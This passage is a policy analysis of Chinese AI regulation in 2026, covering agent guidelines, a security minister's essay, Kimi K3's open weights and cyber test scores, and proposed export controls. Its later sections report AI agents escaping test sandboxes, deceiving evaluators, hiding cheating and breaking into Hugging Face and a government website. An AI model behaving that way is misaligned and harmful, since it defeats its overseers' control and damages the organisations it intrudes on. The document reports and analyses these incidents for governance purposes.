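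Once the mandatory standard is in force, regulators might be able to act before the customer loses her warranty. If the standard required confirmation before an agent deletes data, or a reliable way to undo an agent's actions, an inspector could act against an agent that lacked these safeguards even if it had not yet deleted anything.

### Training and internal use

These rules mostly concern businesses and others that use agents. A frontier developer could comply with all of them and still run its most capable model as an agent inside its own laboratory, with permission to write code, manage servers and help train the next model. The 2023 Interim Measures exempt systems that the public cannot use, the guidelines grade agents by their application and likely effects, and the planned standard has "applications" in its title. Giving the user the final say adds no outside control when the laboratory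 is the user. Yet some of the escapes that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0 began in test environments.

The CAC official said, in Sinocism's translation, that the guidelines embed safety and controllability in research and development as well as in deployment and promotion. The guidelines also call for security standards throughout an agent's life, but the examples given are access to models, connections to other software and the use of added tools. None of the ten safety points calls for developers to test a model for dangerous behaviour during training or before release.

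New ethics rules are a better answer because they apply to model developers. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates a draft by MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and other agencies. According to CSET's summary, companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems must set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. The committee confirms that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026.

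A review of this kind could cover an unreleased model, which the rules on public services do not. Its value in addressing loss of control depends on what committees ask. A committee would have good grounds to demand a test for self-replication, since a model that escapes might endanger lives, but it could also spend its time on bias and politics and claim that was enough. The developer can also appoint its own committee, which is a weak check on a company in a hurry to release. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments, The Straits Times reports.

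Wang Xinrui defends the focus on particular uses. According to China Policy's summary, he argues that AI products change quickly, so "small-incision" laws, which each address one narrow problem, can deal with typical risks, and later legislation can address the legal questions they share. This has worked reasonably well in China, where rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots followed one another within two years. The approach suits harms such as deleted records or lonely teenagers' attachment to chatbots, because regulators can see many cases and learn from them. It is much less suited to the risk of an AI system escaping from a laboratory, since the first serious case might be the one the rules needed to prevent.

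A model AI law first published in 2023 by a team of scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have gone further. It would have required a licence both to develop and to provide the kinds of AI on a "negative list", which would let the state intervene before a model had any users. The proposal has no official standing, and without a government draft we can't tell whether the NDRC or anyone else drafting the AI law has adopted it.

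### Level of uptake

The May guidelines are not binding. They name behavioural problems in agents that officials consider real, but the official explanation of the guidelines cites no test or incident. The planned standard would make some of that guidance binding, creating China's first binding duty aimed at how agents in general behave. How far it would address loss of control depends on its text, which nobody outside the drafting group has seen. It could require agents to stop when told to, or it could cover only passwords and data leaks. None of these measures is known to have delayed or stopped the training or release of a model.

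## Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Rules for agents help organisations keep their own AI systems under control, but do little to stop a person from using one to break into a power company or help grow a dangerous virus. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, made the most prominent Chinese statement of 2026 on such misuse in an essay of 13 September. He listed six security risks from AI, with political subversion first and cyberattack second, and did not include biological or chemical weapons. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattack had entered a new stage.

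### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the journal of the CAC, which also posted it on its WeChat account. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, it ran in the journal's eighth issue of 2026. In the opening paragraph, which Caixin reprinted, Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. The table follows the order of his six passages, which the financial news site JRJ reposted.

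| | Chen's heading | What he describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systemic effect on political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply |
| 2 | Disruptive upgrade of cyber attack and defence | AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of malware, which endangers critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Spying and leaks on a larger scale | Foreign spies mine data with AI, Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign AI products, and open-source agents expose their users' information |
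| 4 | Monopoly that unbalances technological development | Unnamed countries hold others back with sanctions lists, technology controls and closed models |
| 5 | Structural shock to social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind |
| 6 | Fundamental change in warfare | AI helps armies to find targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

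The first three entries all include people misusing AI, but only the second depends on the most capable models. Much less capable models can produce deepfakes or large numbers of fake comments. Chen still put this threat first, introducing it with figures on AI use in China. He wrote that by June 2026, Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users and processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day.

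His ordering is unsurprising, since the ministry oversees the secret police as well as foreign intelligence (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). It also matches China's rules for chatbots, which require the most test questions and filter keywords for political and other forbidden content.

Chen does not list AI escaping human control among the six risks or mention it when describing them. The fifth risk comes closest, but he treats opaque algorithms and automated decisions as problems of law and public order. In the third, he warns that someone could take over a device remotely through an open-source agent, but the owner would then lose control to another person, not to the AI. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States that draws on New York Times reporting, contrasts his emphasis on foreign subversion with American warnings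 that AI might run out of control.

Official media still discussed loss of control. In August the People's Daily had published an article by Xue Lan and Chen Ying, which described AI systems that deceived people, evaded intervention and protected themselves in some experiments. The two scholars wrote that the risk deserved attention even though such behaviour had appeared mainly in simulations. The day after Chen Yixin's essay, TC260 released the third version of the Framework, which includes preventing loss of control as a principle. As a minister in charge of counter-intelligence, Chen Yixin has good reason to concentrate on threats from foreign enemies, so his list is a poor guide to the rest of the government's concerns.

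Chen's essay is more detailed than Xi's remarks at WAIC, but Xi outranks Chen, and the Framework covers many more risks. World Journal nonetheless calls the essay Beijing's highest-level and most detailed account of AI's security risks so far.

### The capability behind the cyber passage

Chen writes that AI is greatly improving malware development and the discovery of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. He says that "some countries and organisations" can now find these flaws in bulk, connect attack paths automatically and complete complex hacking tasks.

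Connecting attack paths matters because one flaw rarely gives an attacker everything they need. In an attack on a power company, one flaw might let the attacker into the public website, a second might expose an employee's password, and a third might give access to the computers that control the grid. Joining these steps used to take a skilled team weeks. If a model can do most of that work, a less skilled attacker can try the same attack on many companies at once.

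Chen cites no test of either model. Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen also gives no example of an attack, and Martin adds that Chen does not claim anyone had used the models against China. But scientists had described similar abilities in frontier models five months earlier. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, where the participants signed a joint statement. Zhang's institute published the text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026). The statement is expert opinion, not Chinese government policy.

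The signatories said frontier systems could already do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in some of the most closely checked software in the world, "including every major operating system and browser". They did not name the models. They predicted that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called some damage "now likely" in the English version and hard to avoid (难以避免) in the Chinese version.

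A case that Anthropic disclosed a few days before Chen's essay gives some support to the claim about skill. Martin reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude for what Anthropic called an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and found several zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case also complicates Chen's account, because the people misusing an American model were apparently Chinese students and not a foreign state.

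There was less evidence of actual harm. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Martin writes that vulnerability reports had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks. Defenders also look for flaws, so the record may partly reflect successful defence.

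A government can reasonably feel threatened by such a model without seeing it used in an attack, particularly if it has no access to the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in mainland China. The London signatories recommended that developers give early access to vetted defenders, who could then fix their systems before a wider release. China would benefit even if no Chinese organisation took part, since a fix to a widely used browser reaches Chinese users too. But foreign defenders have little reason to check software used only in China, such as a provincial water company's control system. Chinese defenders would have to find flaws in that software with weaker tools, while officials in Beijing would have to assume that American intelligence agencies had the stronger ones.

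Chen does not mention China's own cyber operations. Martin recalls leaked technical documents that appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. Beijing routinely denies conducting such attacks.

### Warnings and defence

Some of the most practical official advice in 2026 concerned a tool that people in China were installing on their own computers. This was OpenClaw, the open-source agent nicknamed "the lobster" (龙虾), which Chen cites in his passage on leaks. The industry ministry and the national internet emergency centre each published warnings about it, according to 人民日报海外版 (2026), the overseas edition of the People's Daily. The warnings identified four serious dangers:

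- instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, known as prompt injection
- mistaken operations by the agent
- malicious plug-ins
- ordinary security flaws

The two bodies told users to restrict the agent's network access, protect passwords and other credentials, check where plug-ins come from and install updates. The newspaper describes the regulators' approach as neither a blanket ban nor unrestricted use. This guidance, mostly for users, would help companies defend themselves but would not prevent an attacker from using a capable model.

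Chen's own proposals, as two newspapers describe them, are broader and would strengthen both China's defences and its AI industry. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that his first priority is Party leadership over the internet and data, followed by closer cooperation between departments and better warning of risks. He also wants a supervision platform for AI safety and regular guides on preventing security risks. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, adds that he calls for fixing weaknesses promptly and doing more research on chips, development frameworks and other core technologies. Neither newspaper mentions a proposal that developers test their models for hacking ability or delay the release of a dangerous one.

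Limits on foreign models could address only some of his concerns. Officials can already use the filing process to keep an unapproved foreign chatbot off the market, and stricter limits might stop employees from pasting state or commercial secrets into foreign products. But Chinese restrictions can't stop someone abroad from using Claude Mythos to attack a Chinese network. To reduce that danger, Beijing would have to improve its defences or persuade the United States to control who can use the model.

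Chinese authorities have been testing whether AI can help defend against cyberattacks. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az reports that 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in national trials, where they looked for vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and tried to spot suspicious activity by AI agents. The last task fits the concern in Framework 3.0 that an agent with a legitimate job might start an attack by itself. Zerkalo.az gives no results and does not link the trials to the two American models. The authorities may have planned the trials before either model became a concern, since large trials take time to organise.

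Researchers also had their own reasons to work on the problem. In *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity*, an article in a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal, Chen Kai and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that are growing stealthier and changing quickly. They write that these attacks, together with the state's urgent demand for security, are changing how government, research institutes and companies work together.

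Open-weight models appeal to Chinese defenders because a power company, for example, can run one on its own computers and search its network for flaws without sharing the results with anyone else. If it used a model on a foreign server, it would have to send abroad the kind of information that Chen wants to keep in China. But attackers can download the same open-weight models, and developers cannot recall them after release. The London signatories therefore considered it especially important to test these models and, where necessary, delay their release.

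### Biological and chemical weapons

Chinese policy has opposed terrorist misuse of AI since at least October 2023, when Xi put forward the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (中国网信网, 2023). It calls for countries to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs from misusing the technology. The Framework has listed help with biological and chemical weapons as a risk since its first version, and it advises developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

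Despite this advice, the rules for chatbots do not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. A developer's ethics committee could ask for such a test or decide that it was unnecessary.

Such a test would have to measure what the model adds to a person's own abilities. Researchers give two similar groups of people the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure with a harmless virus, and let only one group use the model. If that group does much better, the model has given it "uplift". A model that refuses every obviously dangerous question can still provide uplift by answering a series of innocent-looking ones.

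China also controls the laboratory work that an attacker would need. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, divides biotechnology research into three risk levels and requires approval or filing for the top two. Buyers of certain equipment and biological agents must register them. These controls apply wherever an attacker got the idea, so they could stop someone whom an AI model had already helped, but only if that person needed something the authorities monitor.

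The London signatories thought the biological danger was following the same path as the cyber one, but more slowly. They wrote that within two years frontier systems had gone from scoring below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies had found that the systems helped people write virology protocols considerably better than the internet alone did. By mid-2025 the systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This evidence is serious, but it doesn't show that a beginner could produce a weapon, because writing a good protocol is easier than carrying it out.

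Several of the signatories' proposals would fit Chinese practice fairly well. For open-weight models, they recommend filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, much as the Framework does. They admit that filtering is not a lasting solution by itself, but think it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities while better protection develops. Filtering is also one of the few safeguards a developer can build in before releasing the weights, so the Framework's advice is more useful for China's many open models than for closed ones.

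They also propose oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to models that might give substantial biological help, so that developers would not make the most serious judgements alone. The CAC could get this access through the filing process, but it would need biologists to run the tests. The signatories' most urgent proposal for biology is that governments require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would give officials another chance to stop an attacker.

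Other Chinese experts were discussing the same dangers. In March 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal groups and other non-state actors, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. One contributor wrote about domestic ways to reduce the risk, and another asked whether China and the United States could contain it. Officials could draw on these essays, as they could on the London statement, but neither shows which ideas they will adopt.

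### Whether a rival makes Beijing move faster

Cyber and biological misuse have reached the same level on the scale of uptake. Official guidance covers both, but the rules for chatbots do not require developers to test for either. But cyberattacks have received much more attention. A senior minister has named particular models, two official bodies have issued practical warnings about an AI agent, and national trials have tested AI for defence. Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 risk report dropped its coverage of biological and chemical weapons and expanded its cyberattack tests.

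One possible explanation is that Beijing acts faster on a threat it can attribute to a rival. World Journal, citing the New York Times, reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, takes Chen's essay as proof that China sees foreign AI models as a direct threat. Gao thinks Beijing treats AI safety as a contest rather than a shared humanitarian task, and he reads the essay as a message to Chinese companies and foreign competitors that political security would not give way to an international agreement.

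Gao's reading fits the essay's tone, but it relies heavily on one author. State security ministers usually write about hostile foreigners, and Chen also called for deeper international cooperation. A few weeks earlier, Xue Lan and Chen Ying had written in the Party's newspaper that the risks were a common problem no country could handle alone.

The order of events gives the explanation some support. In the 2025 version of the Framework, the passage on weapons knowledge attracted more comment than anything on hacking. Cyberattack became the leading concern only in 2026, and Chen treats the two American models as the turning point. But models that could do weeks of expert hacking work in hours also became available around then. Officials who cared only about the danger, not who built the models, would have changed their priorities at about the same time. The London signatories, who came from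 both sides of the rivalry, also put cyberattack first.

OpenClaw is a better test because the warnings about it did not depend on blaming another state. Officials worried about malicious plug-ins, security flaws and careless users, and still acted quickly. This suggests that familiarity with a type of risk also matters. The CAC, the industry ministry, the emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security all deal with computer networks every day and already have channels for issuing alerts about them, but an AI model that helps with virology falls outside the usual work of most of these bodies.

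Blaming a rival may therefore explain Chen's choice of examples better than it explains the speed of the response. It may also affect policy, because officials who see American models as the danger have reason to favour stronger Chinese models and better defences, and to see restraint at home as a handicap. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown even as it warned of threats to China's stability. A Chinese company's model with the same hacking ability would be a better test of the explanation. Officials who feared the ability itself would want to limit the model's release, while those who mainly feared American possession of it might welcome the model.

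## Kimi K3, open weights and the proposed export controls

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that can carry out parts of a cyberattack by itself, and published its weights for anyone to download. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop people from using it for hacking. The case is a good test of whether Chinese policy affects decisions to release models, because this time Beijing had authority over the company. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls that would cover models of K3's size, though it named no model.

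### The release and the foreign tests

Moonshot announced K3 during WAIC, which ran from 17 to 20 July, and DigiChina says the timing seemed coordinated with the conference. An employee at Moonshot's stand told Samm Sacks of the think tank New America that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment". Moonshot had released the weights and a technical report by 28 July, according to the weekly digest from the Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, processes text and images, and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot also published three tools it had used in training. The digest mentions no safety evaluation, though a short news item could have left one out.

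Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and includes 41 flaws from the Chrome browser. The other simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

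| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

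The gap between K3 and the American models is smaller in practice than in the table. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have those safeguards. K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, so an ordinary user can use its full ability.

On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, reported that K3 had escaped from one of the British institute's test environments. Neither the institute nor Moonshot had commented when The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report, *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Unlike some American models that summer, K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, said K3 lacked guardrails and called it "a very good hacking model". According to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's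 AI model escapes testing sandbox*, the firm also warned that other models with strong reasoning and similar access could probably do the same. That suggests a weakness in the test environment as well as in K3.

### What Chinese rules required of Moonshot

Moonshot had to complete the usual security assessment and algorithm filing to offer K3 to the Chinese public as a chatbot. The 2023 rules that require these steps regulate services, so they are poorly suited to downloadable weights. They do not apply to a foreign company that runs K3 on its own servers for foreign users.

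The ethics measures of April 2026 could have applied to K3 before its release, but only if the review committee chose to consider hacking. Moonshot had not joined the industry's voluntary safety commitments by mid-2025. Accounts of K3's release do not describe how Moonshot handled its filing or its ethics review. None of these rules required the company to measure K3's hacking ability or to withhold the weights if the result was worrying.

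The clearest official reaction to K3 was praise. On 31 July, eight days after the British and American assessment, an NDRC spokesman named Moonshot and DeepSeek as examples of China's progress in AI, according to the digest. He added that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. He did not mention the assessment, which is not surprising because he was speaking about the economy in the first half of the year. But none of the press reports on the foreign findings mentions a response from the CAC or any other Chinese authority.

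By August, an authority also had little left to decide. The CAC could have suspended Moonshot's chatbot in China, but it could not have retrieved copies of K3 from computers abroad.

### The argument over open weights

Critics of open release usually point out that users can strip out a model's safeguards, but K3's users would hardly need to. Frontier Security drew attention to what "adversarial actors" could do with a public model. Attackers who run K3 on their own machines have no provider to notice what they are doing and cut them off.

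Open models also limit how much protection closed developers can provide by restricting their own models. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the estimate is right, restrictions on a closed model delay an attacker by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix software, but they must repeat the work with every new generation of models.

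The best evidence in favour of open weights comes from Hugging Face's investigation of July's intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used China's GLM-5.2 for the analysis after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Such forensic work involves reading malicious code and reconstructing what an attacker did, so a model that refuses to discuss hacking is poorly suited to it. Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt the models. The argument is especially strong in China because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there.

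American companies make a similar case. That July, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta were among 25 signatories of an open letter supporting open-weight models, partly on the grounds that they reduce risk. Within about a week, 35 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, according to the digest. Many signatories would profit from wide use of open models, but the Hugging Face case shows that the security benefit is real.

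However, GLM-5.2 was weaker than K3 on both of the institutes' tests, so Hugging Face's experience does not show that defenders need open models as capable as K3, let alone its successors. A government could allow the release of models like GLM-5.2 while holding back much stronger ones or offering them only to vetted security teams. Defenders will need better tools as attackers get them, as supporters of open release could point out, but vetted access would provide those tools without also giving them to attackers.

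Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina after WAIC, reported speculation that Chinese companies would not be able to keep publishing their models for much longer. Rising training costs make it more tempting to keep models closed and charge for them, and the risks of release grow as the models improve. Xi had just endorsed open source, but the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Rebecca Arcesati could not tell whether such restrictions would come from concern about unsafe AI or from a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad.

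### The October draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. The catalogue dates from 2001. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American assets, according to Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

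Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A large model could fall under the controls in several ways.

| What brings a large model under the controls | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
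| Training on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data | Export ban |
| Training on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety | Licence, with exceptions |
| At least 10²⁶ operations of computing | Licence for the core technology |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Licence for the core technology |
| A place in the world's top ten | Licence for the core technology |

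Bloomberg's report combines two of these conditions, describing a control on models that have 2 trillion parameters and were trained on important data. In closer readings, the law firm and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) treat the data test as a separate condition, and any one of the last three conditions in the table is enough to trigger the control. The difference matters for K3 because its size is public but its training data is not.

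The "core technology" includes weights, important checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training and running it efficiently.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Chinese developers are short of chips and often use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Some arithmetic shows how far this keeps computing down. By a common rule of thumb,

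training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses 95 billion of them per token. Its training would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 175 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion if it used all its parameters for every token. The parameter test applies to the model in either case. Epoch counts four Chinese models over 2 trillion parameters, including K3. However, a company could avoid the test by building a model just below the limit.

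The top-ten test is the least predictable because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. The test uses public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, so a model could need a licence because of a high safety ranking.

Size, computing and rank are rough measures of ability, and none of them shows whether a model is dangerous. Two other items in the draft address danger more directly. The first would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The second would require a licence to export technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders use it too.

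The exceptions are broad. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry promises automatic licences for restricted AI technology that a company wants to release as open source, which would allow export almost as soon as the company files for it (即报即出), according to the ministry's answers to the press, reprinted by the technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Automatic licences would also apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

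### The draft applied to K3 and a successor

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the proposed limit, but its weights would be exempt because Moonshot published them in July. People abroad could keep downloading them. Moonshot would need a licence only to export core technology it had kept private, for example if it sold K3's training code to a foreign company.

If Moonshot then builds a successor with 4 trillion parameters but has not yet released it, the company's obligations depend on how foreigners get access to it.

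| What Moonshot does with the successor | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an online interface for programmers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it abroad on its own cloud servers | Automatic licence possible |
| Gives the weights to a foreign bank to run on the bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
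| Tries to export it after training it on core data | Ban |

The proposed controls would license publication of the weights more quickly than their transfer to the bank (second and fourth rows of the table), although publication carries the greater risk of misuse. The bank is a known customer that officials can investigate, and it would have reason to guard the weights. If Moonshot publishes them, the bank can still get them, but so can any criminal group.

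The ban on malicious-code technology could change this result. Automatic licences are for restricted technologies, so a model that officials had classed as banned could not get one. If a test showed that the successor could write and disguise malware at the specified level, officials could argue that publishing the weights would be a prohibited export. That would be the most direct way for a finding of danger to stop a release. The ministry has not said whether the item covers a general model with this ability or only tools built for the purpose. The published explanations mention no duty to test for it.

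### Human control or keeping technology at home

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. According to Global Times, its spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or other hostile groups acquired it. The controls were meant to prevent misuse and ensure that AI remains under human control. This wording is very close to Xi's at WAIC, and the ministry has attached his phrase about human control to a measure with legal force.

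The reasoning holds for misuse, at least by people abroad, but it is much harder to see how an export licence would keep an AI system under human control. A model could escape from a laboratory in Beijing without going through any export procedure, and the draft does not limit what developers train, run or release inside China.

Several commentators think the draft's main aim is to keep valuable technology at home. Chinese analysts in state media likewise described updates to the catalogue as a way of "preventing the outflow of core technologies" (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* criticises American investment rules for pushing Chinese start-ups to move abroad, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and took its team and technology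 to the United States. The draft would make such departures harder. ChinaTalk notes that deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, which Beijing reversed, would also need an export licence.

The rest of the list supports this reading, since it includes gene therapy, solar panel production, and designs for AI and memory chips, which have little to do with AI escaping control. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries where China had a growing edge, and that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". The ministry says the draft is routine and not aimed at any country, and that companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technologies freely.

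Officials may see little need to choose between the two aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. ChinaTalk also sorts the AI items into those that mostly protect intellectual property, including frontier models, and those that mostly protect the state, including cyber capabilities. That division seems right, since the size and ranking tests identify what is commercially valuable and the malicious-code ban covers what is dangerous.

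Neither aim explains the automatic licences for open source, since publishing weights gives valuable technology away and makes it available to attackers. The most likely reason is that Beijing still wants the foreign users and influence that open models bring. Open release still leaves the training data and much of the training code with the company, so the draft would let foreigners have the finished model while protecting much of the knowledge of how to make one.

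### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft and said the consultation had "concluded recently". No final catalogue appeared to be public by late November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a 20 November note from the law firm Akin, describes the range of technologies as still unsettled.

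One part of the proposed controls, a registration requirement, is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had begun but not completed. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the ministry wants better data before it settles the final list. The registration form also has a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

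The first known results came within a week. On 22 October a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The post mentioned no safety test or change to any model. The account presumably wanted to reassure the industry, so it probably would not have reported a refusal. The draft may speed up some releases, because weights that companies publish before the final catalogue takes effect will count as public.

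No Chinese authority is known to have mentioned the foreign findings about K3, so they did not reach even the first level of uptake. The registration requirement is a binding duty, the third level, though the ministry's explanation specifies no penalty for ignoring it. Exporting listed technology triggers the duty, regardless of what tests have shown about the model. For open-weight models, registration could still be useful to a regulator worried about misuse, because it can give officials notice while they can still stop a release. In the two cases known so far, the releases went ahead.

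## Beijing's response to the 2026 incidents and to calls for slower development

No Chinese authority is known to have commented on the foreign tests of Kimi K3, but officials did react to what American models did that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their closed environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the environment's isolation, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

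### How officials and state media described the breach

The most specific official remark came on 1 September from Wang Lihong, the senior CAC official. Wang asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real production systems, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Every part of that description fits the Hugging Face breach, although Wang named no company or model in the reported remarks. The remarks are more concrete than Xi's at WAIC six weeks earlier because they describe behaviour that engineers can test for.

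Officials do sometimes name American products. In July, shortly before news of the breach, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to the tool to catch people who copied its models, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*. One plausible reason for the different treatment is that Chinese users could act on an alert about Claude Code, for example by removing the program, but had nothing to patch in response to the escaped agents.

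State media named OpenAI and gave much more detail. On 28 September the city broadcaster of Qingzhou, in Shandong province, posted a long feature on the breach, drawing on a briefing published a week earlier by the UN's independent scientific panel on AI. According to this account, the agents set up communication between environments that were supposed to be separate, deceived their evaluators, tried to hide their cheating and finally entered Hugging Face's systems, all without human instruction.

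Zeng Yi, who appeared in the feature as a professor at Renmin University, said the agents had not meant to hurt anyone. He explained that people sometimes solve problems unethically, that AI systems learn these methods from the internet, and that these agents had not been trained well enough to avoid them. Foreign researchers would call this a failure of alignment, and Rebecca Arcesati doubted that China's leaders worry about alignment. Zeng advises officials but does not speak for them, so his appearance shows only that a state broadcaster was willing to air the idea.

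He also thought that good guardrails and firm outside supervision would have prevented most such escapes. He blamed companies' weak self-discipline and the policies of the countries where the incidents happened, in practice the United States. He wanted a neutral body between government and industry to look for dangers that companies miss. This remedy would apply just as well in China, where no rule requires developers to submit unreleased models to such a body.

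The feature also covered a case that Australia's prime minister had described to the UN. He had said that in June an OpenAI agent entered, without permission, a government website with health insurance statistics and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said that agents could in theory reach traffic lights or police systems, though he did not think this was imminent.

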